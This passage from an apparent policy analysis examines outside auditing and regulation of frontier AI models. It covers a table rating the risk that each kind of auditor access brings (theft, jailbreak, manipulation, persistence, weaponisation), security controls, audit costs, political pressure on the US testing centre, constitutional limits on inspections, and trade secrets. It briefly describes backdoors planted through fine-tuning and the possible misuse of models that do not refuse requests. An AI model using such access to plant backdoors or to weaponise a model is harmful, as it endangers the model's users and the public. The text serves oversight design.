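The report treats weaponisation, the use of a model to do real harm, as a possible result of the others. A "high" rating means that an attack would be much harder without that kind of access. "Medium" means that the access makes the attack noticeably easier, and "low" that it helps only a little. The report's summary counts six types of access, but its table has eight rows:

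| Access to | Theft | Reconstruction | Manipulation | Jailbreak | Exposure | Stolen login | Persistence | Weaponisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries and answers | Medium | Low | – | High | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Model internals, to read | High | Medium | – | Medium | High | Medium | – | Medium |
| Model internals, to change | Medium | – | High | High | Medium | Medium | High | High |
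| System settings | – | – | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium | – |
| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | High | Medium | – | Medium |
| Test data and results | – | Medium | Low | Medium | High | Medium | – | Low |
| Connected tools | – | – | – | Medium | – | – | High | – |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Medium | High | High | Medium |

Hurel and colleagues consider queries and test results the least risky kinds of access overall, and permission to change a model's internals the riskiest. This includes fine-tuning, which auditors use to check whether a model has hidden skills. The danger is much smaller if the auditor fine-tunes a separate copy that the developer then deletes, because a backdoor in that copy never reaches customers. They therefore recommend fine-tuning in a sealed environment.

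The row for reading internals gives the same "high" rating for theft risk to an auditor who sees a few activations through a controlled interface and to one who can read all the weights. The table also has no row for staff interviews, meeting minutes or records of which jobs ran on which chips, none of which contains the model.

### Controls, and who has to run them

Most of the recommended controls are ordinary computer security. The report suggests guarding against theft with secure enclaves, session logs, environments that nothing can leave, and contracts that require evaluators to destroy data afterwards. It also suggests hardware security keys to protect against stolen logins, and accounts that expire automatically to prevent lingering access. Developers would run all the technical controls and share responsibility for most of the rest with evaluators.

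Google, which has its own models to protect, supported the project. That is a reason to look closely at the ratings, though the report argues for making outside access workable. A bigger limitation is that the ratings cover evaluation companies and independent researchers but not government regulators, whom Hurel and colleagues left out of scope.

A government differs from a private evaluator in ways that affect several of the controls. It can prosecute an official who leaks, but foreign intelligence services have more reason to break into its computers. It may be unable to promise to destroy files because the law requires it to keep them. And a developer can't drop a careless regulator the way it could end a contract with a careless evaluator.

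### Money, delay and repeated requests

There are few published figures on what oversight costs developers. Brundage and colleagues put the cost of a basic AAL-1 audit at $300,000 to $600,000. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, they expect costs to rise with the level of assurance, though automation should reduce some of them. Staff time could cost about as much as the audit. If ten engineers who each earn $1 million a year spent three weeks answering an auditor's questions, that would cost about $580,000. Those engineers may also be the people the company needs most when a training run goes wrong.

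Delay can cost far more. At $2 per chip-hour, the 20,000 chips in the example cluster cost $960,000 a day. If a two-week review left them idle, the developer would lose more than $13 million, over a quarter of the cost of the example training run. In practice, the developer would use the chips for other work and would mainly lose two weeks of sales or of its lead over a rival. Reviewing the model during training avoids most of these losses, which is a reason to give examiners access early.

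Replaying 3% of the example run would take about $1.5 million of chip time. Gradient comparison would cost about $7 million if the 14.3% from the small fine-tuning test held at this scale. Confidential testing in an enclave is cheap by comparison because the slowdown affects only the test. Enclaves would become expensive if a regulator required the developer to serve all its customers from them.

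Several governments may also ask for the same thing. News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California and dozens of countries want mandatory audits. If twelve of them each required their own three-week audit, a developer would spend 36 weeks of the year being audited. A single incident could already require separate reports to the EU and California, under different definitions and deadlines, and New York will add its own reporting requirement in January.

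Governments could accept one another's audits, and Hurel and colleagues want rules that at least don't contradict each other across borders. Shared audits would reduce costs and the number of places that hold sensitive material. But one lenient or mistaken auditor would then mislead every government that relied on the report.

### When the government is the danger

An agency can lose the information it collects to hackers. In 2020, a group that the US government later linked to Russian intelligence broke into several federal departments through software from SolarWinds. One was the Commerce Department, which houses the American testing centre, CAISI, and would house the new regulator under all three main proposals in Congress.

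Better security offers less protection against political pressure. Officials at CAISI, now renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to two former officials who spoke anonymously to the Associated Press (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had relayed a similar account from The Information, which cited a White House official. It described a plan to move three senior staff to the White House, where they would report to the president's science and technology director and the national cyber director.

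The centre is in a weak position to resist pressure. One director lost the job within days of being hired in April. *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the next, Chris Fall, resigned in July. The head of the centre's parent institute has run it since. The centre's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. By Brundage and colleagues' estimate, that would pay for 16 to 33 AAL-1 audits if the centre did nothing else.

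Critics told the AP that officials might alter or tone down findings to please the industry. Others argued that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. The AP's report doesn't show that anyone has changed a finding, but the centre has stopped publishing its reports on AI systems, so outsiders would have little chance of noticing if someone did.

As an inexpensive safeguard, the centre could publish a hash of each report on the day its testers finish it. If Congress later obtained the report, it could check that nobody had edited it since. This wouldn't help if someone pressured the testers while they were still writing.

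A government can also influence the results by choosing who does the testing. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing evaluators too close to the leading companies. Critics have singled out people at METR for this and for their ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement long interested in AI risk. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. METR replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended and that METR takes no funding from frontier developers (though it accepted free computing from OpenAI for that investigation).

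Questions about conflicts of interest are fair, but a government could use them selectively to exclude evaluators whose findings it dislikes. Few people understand frontier models well without having worked with the companies that build them. Publishing rules on conflicts and applying them to every evaluator would make selective exclusion easier to spot.

Elon Musk has suggested that American and Chinese developers review each other's models. This would solve the shortage of expertise, but it would give access to the people who could gain most from misusing it. Hurel and colleagues list competitors among the main suspects for model theft. An official could do similar damage by passing one company's methods to a favoured rival or by reviewing the rival's model first.

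A government could also use its access for purposes other than oversight. An intelligence agency might want the testers' versions of a model, which don't refuse requests, for cyberattacks or surveillance. If one agency had standing access to such versions from every leading developer, whoever controlled it would have abilities that no court or legislature had approved. Testing on the company's machines, with access that expires and logs that both sides keep, would make this misuse harder to hide.

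### Surprise inspections and the US Constitution

American law limits how inspectors can get access. The Fourth Amendment prohibits unreasonable searches of business premises as well as homes. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the US Supreme Court considered a city rule that required hotels to show their guest records to any police officer on demand. An owner who refused could go to jail for six months. The Court struck the rule down, five to four, because owners had no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand before they faced a penalty.

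The Court described several ways to inspect lawfully:

- An officer can issue an administrative subpoena, usually a simple form, without evidence of a violation. The owner can then challenge it before anyone searches.
- If surprise matters, officials can get a warrant without telling the owner.
- If an officer reasonably suspects that the owner will tamper with the records, the officer can guard them until the hearing.
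- The owner can consent.

As an exception, officials may inspect businesses in "closely regulated" industries without a warrant. The Court had recognised only four such industries in 45 years: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and car junkyards. Even in these, the government must have a substantial interest, warrantless inspections must be necessary, and the law must make them regular and predictable enough to take the place of a warrant.

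Supporters of AI inspections could argue that frontier AI resembles mining, which the Court has allowed officials to inspect without a warrant partly because it is so dangerous. But that exception also depends on a history of close oversight, and the first state law on catastrophic AI risk took effect only this year. Little wrote in *An “opportunity for precompliance review” is constitutionally required* that *Patel* appeared to narrow the exception. A law that let officials enter a developer's offices unannounced and punish anyone who refused would therefore risk being struck down.

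Most of the oversight a domestic regulator would want doesn't require that power. *Patel* left in place the city's rule that hotels keep records, so a law requiring developers to keep logs and checkpoints would probably be easier to defend in court. The regulator could then subpoena those records. A developer might delete files while it contested the subpoena, but if it had already sent the regulator hashes of its checkpoints, it would have to explain why it couldn't produce the matching files.

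### Trade secrets in government hands

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property that it takes. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), the US Supreme Court held that such property can include trade secrets a company has given to the government. Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on health, safety and environmental data for its pesticides. The Environmental Protection Agency could publish some of that data and use it to assess competitors' applications.

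Whether this was a taking depended on what the law guaranteed when Monsanto submitted the data. Before October 1972, the law did not guarantee confidentiality for such data, so Monsanto had no claim. From then until the end of September 1978, companies could mark material as secret and the law guaranteed its confidentiality, so later disclosure or use could be a taking. After that, the law specified in advance what the agency might do with the data, so a company that still submitted it in return for permission to sell its product could hardly claim a taking.

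Legislators who write AI laws should therefore decide at the start what a regulator may publish or share, because a broad promise of secrecy can be expensive to withdraw. The reasoning in *Monsanto* also applies better to a licensing scheme than to a demand for old files. A developer that applies for approval knows the terms and gets something in return, while one that must hand over records from an earlier training run may not have expected the demand. Even if there is a taking, the Court said the remedy is compensation, and the lower court had been wrong to block the pesticide law.

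xAI is testing these limits in California. In December 2025 it sued to stop the state's separate law on training data, which requires developers to publish a high-level summary of their datasets. The company called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) reports that in March a federal judge refused to suspend the law because xAI hadn't shown that it was likely to win. IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* notes that the case continues, with an appeal to the Ninth Circuit. Because the California law concerns publication, a victory for xAI wouldn't necessarily stop a regulator from seeing the same information in confidence.

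Confidential files can still reach the public through records requests. The federal Freedom of Information Act exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information that companies give agencies. The Supreme Court held in 2019 that this exemption covers at least information a company normally keeps private and supplies under an assurance of privacy. A separate exemption covers bank examination reports, and Congress could write a similar one for reports by examiners at AI companies. It is also a crime for federal employees to disclose trade secrets without authority, but the Supreme Court warned in *Monsanto* that this law doesn't guarantee confidentiality, because it punishes only unauthorised disclosure.

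Secrecy can protect the government as well as the company. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, reports that the group Protect Democracy had to sue to learn how federal officials evaluate frontier models. The government released 132 pages, which in his view revealed the framework only "very partly". A developer's source code needs very different protection from the rules officials use to evaluate models, so an exemption written for the code shouldn't cover the rules.

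Article 78 of the EU AI Act puts more of the duty of confidentiality on the regulator. Everyone who applies the Act must protect trade secrets, including source code. Authorities may request only data that is strictly necessary, must secure it against hackers, and must delete it when they no longer need it. They may share it with a foreign regulator only under an arrangement that guarantees adequate confidentiality. EU trade secrets law makes exceptions, for example when someone reveals wrongdoing to protect the public interest.

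Requiring a regulator to delete a developer's files reduces what a thief could find, but the regulator may want to compare this year's logs with a claim the developer makes in three years. The regulator could keep hashes of the files, delete the files themselves and require the developer to preserve the originals.

### Are developers exaggerating?

Developers have an incentive to call embarrassing material secret, and xAI's objection shows that they can claim secrecy even for a high-level summary. *Frontier AI Auditing* points out that companies routinely show sensitive information to financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers under strict terms. Hurel and colleagues cite research that found large differences between AI companies, some of which gave outsiders almost no access to unreleased models. Those companies have similar secrets and face similar risks of theft, so security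 alone probably doesn't explain the differences.

The argument against deeper access is that every additional person with access creates another route to theft, and nobody can recall stolen weights. In 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full weights soon appeared on a public file-sharing network. In 2025 thieves stole access tokens from a chatbot supplier that Salesforce customers trusted, and used them to copy large volumes of those customers' data. But none of the cases in the RUSI report involves an outside evaluator leaking a closed frontier model. Some involve a company's own staff, such as the former Google engineer whom American prosecutors charged with stealing details of its AI data centres.

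The risk an inspector adds depends mostly on where the material goes. If 500 employees can already read a set of training logs, ten inspectors who read them on the company's computers increase the number of readers by 2%. If the inspectors take a copy back to their agency, anyone who can get into the agency's network could steal it, and the company can no longer see who opens the file. A developer that calls a document too secret for a regulator, but has shown it to its cloud supplier or a prospective investor, will struggle to explain why an official can't read it in the company's own office.
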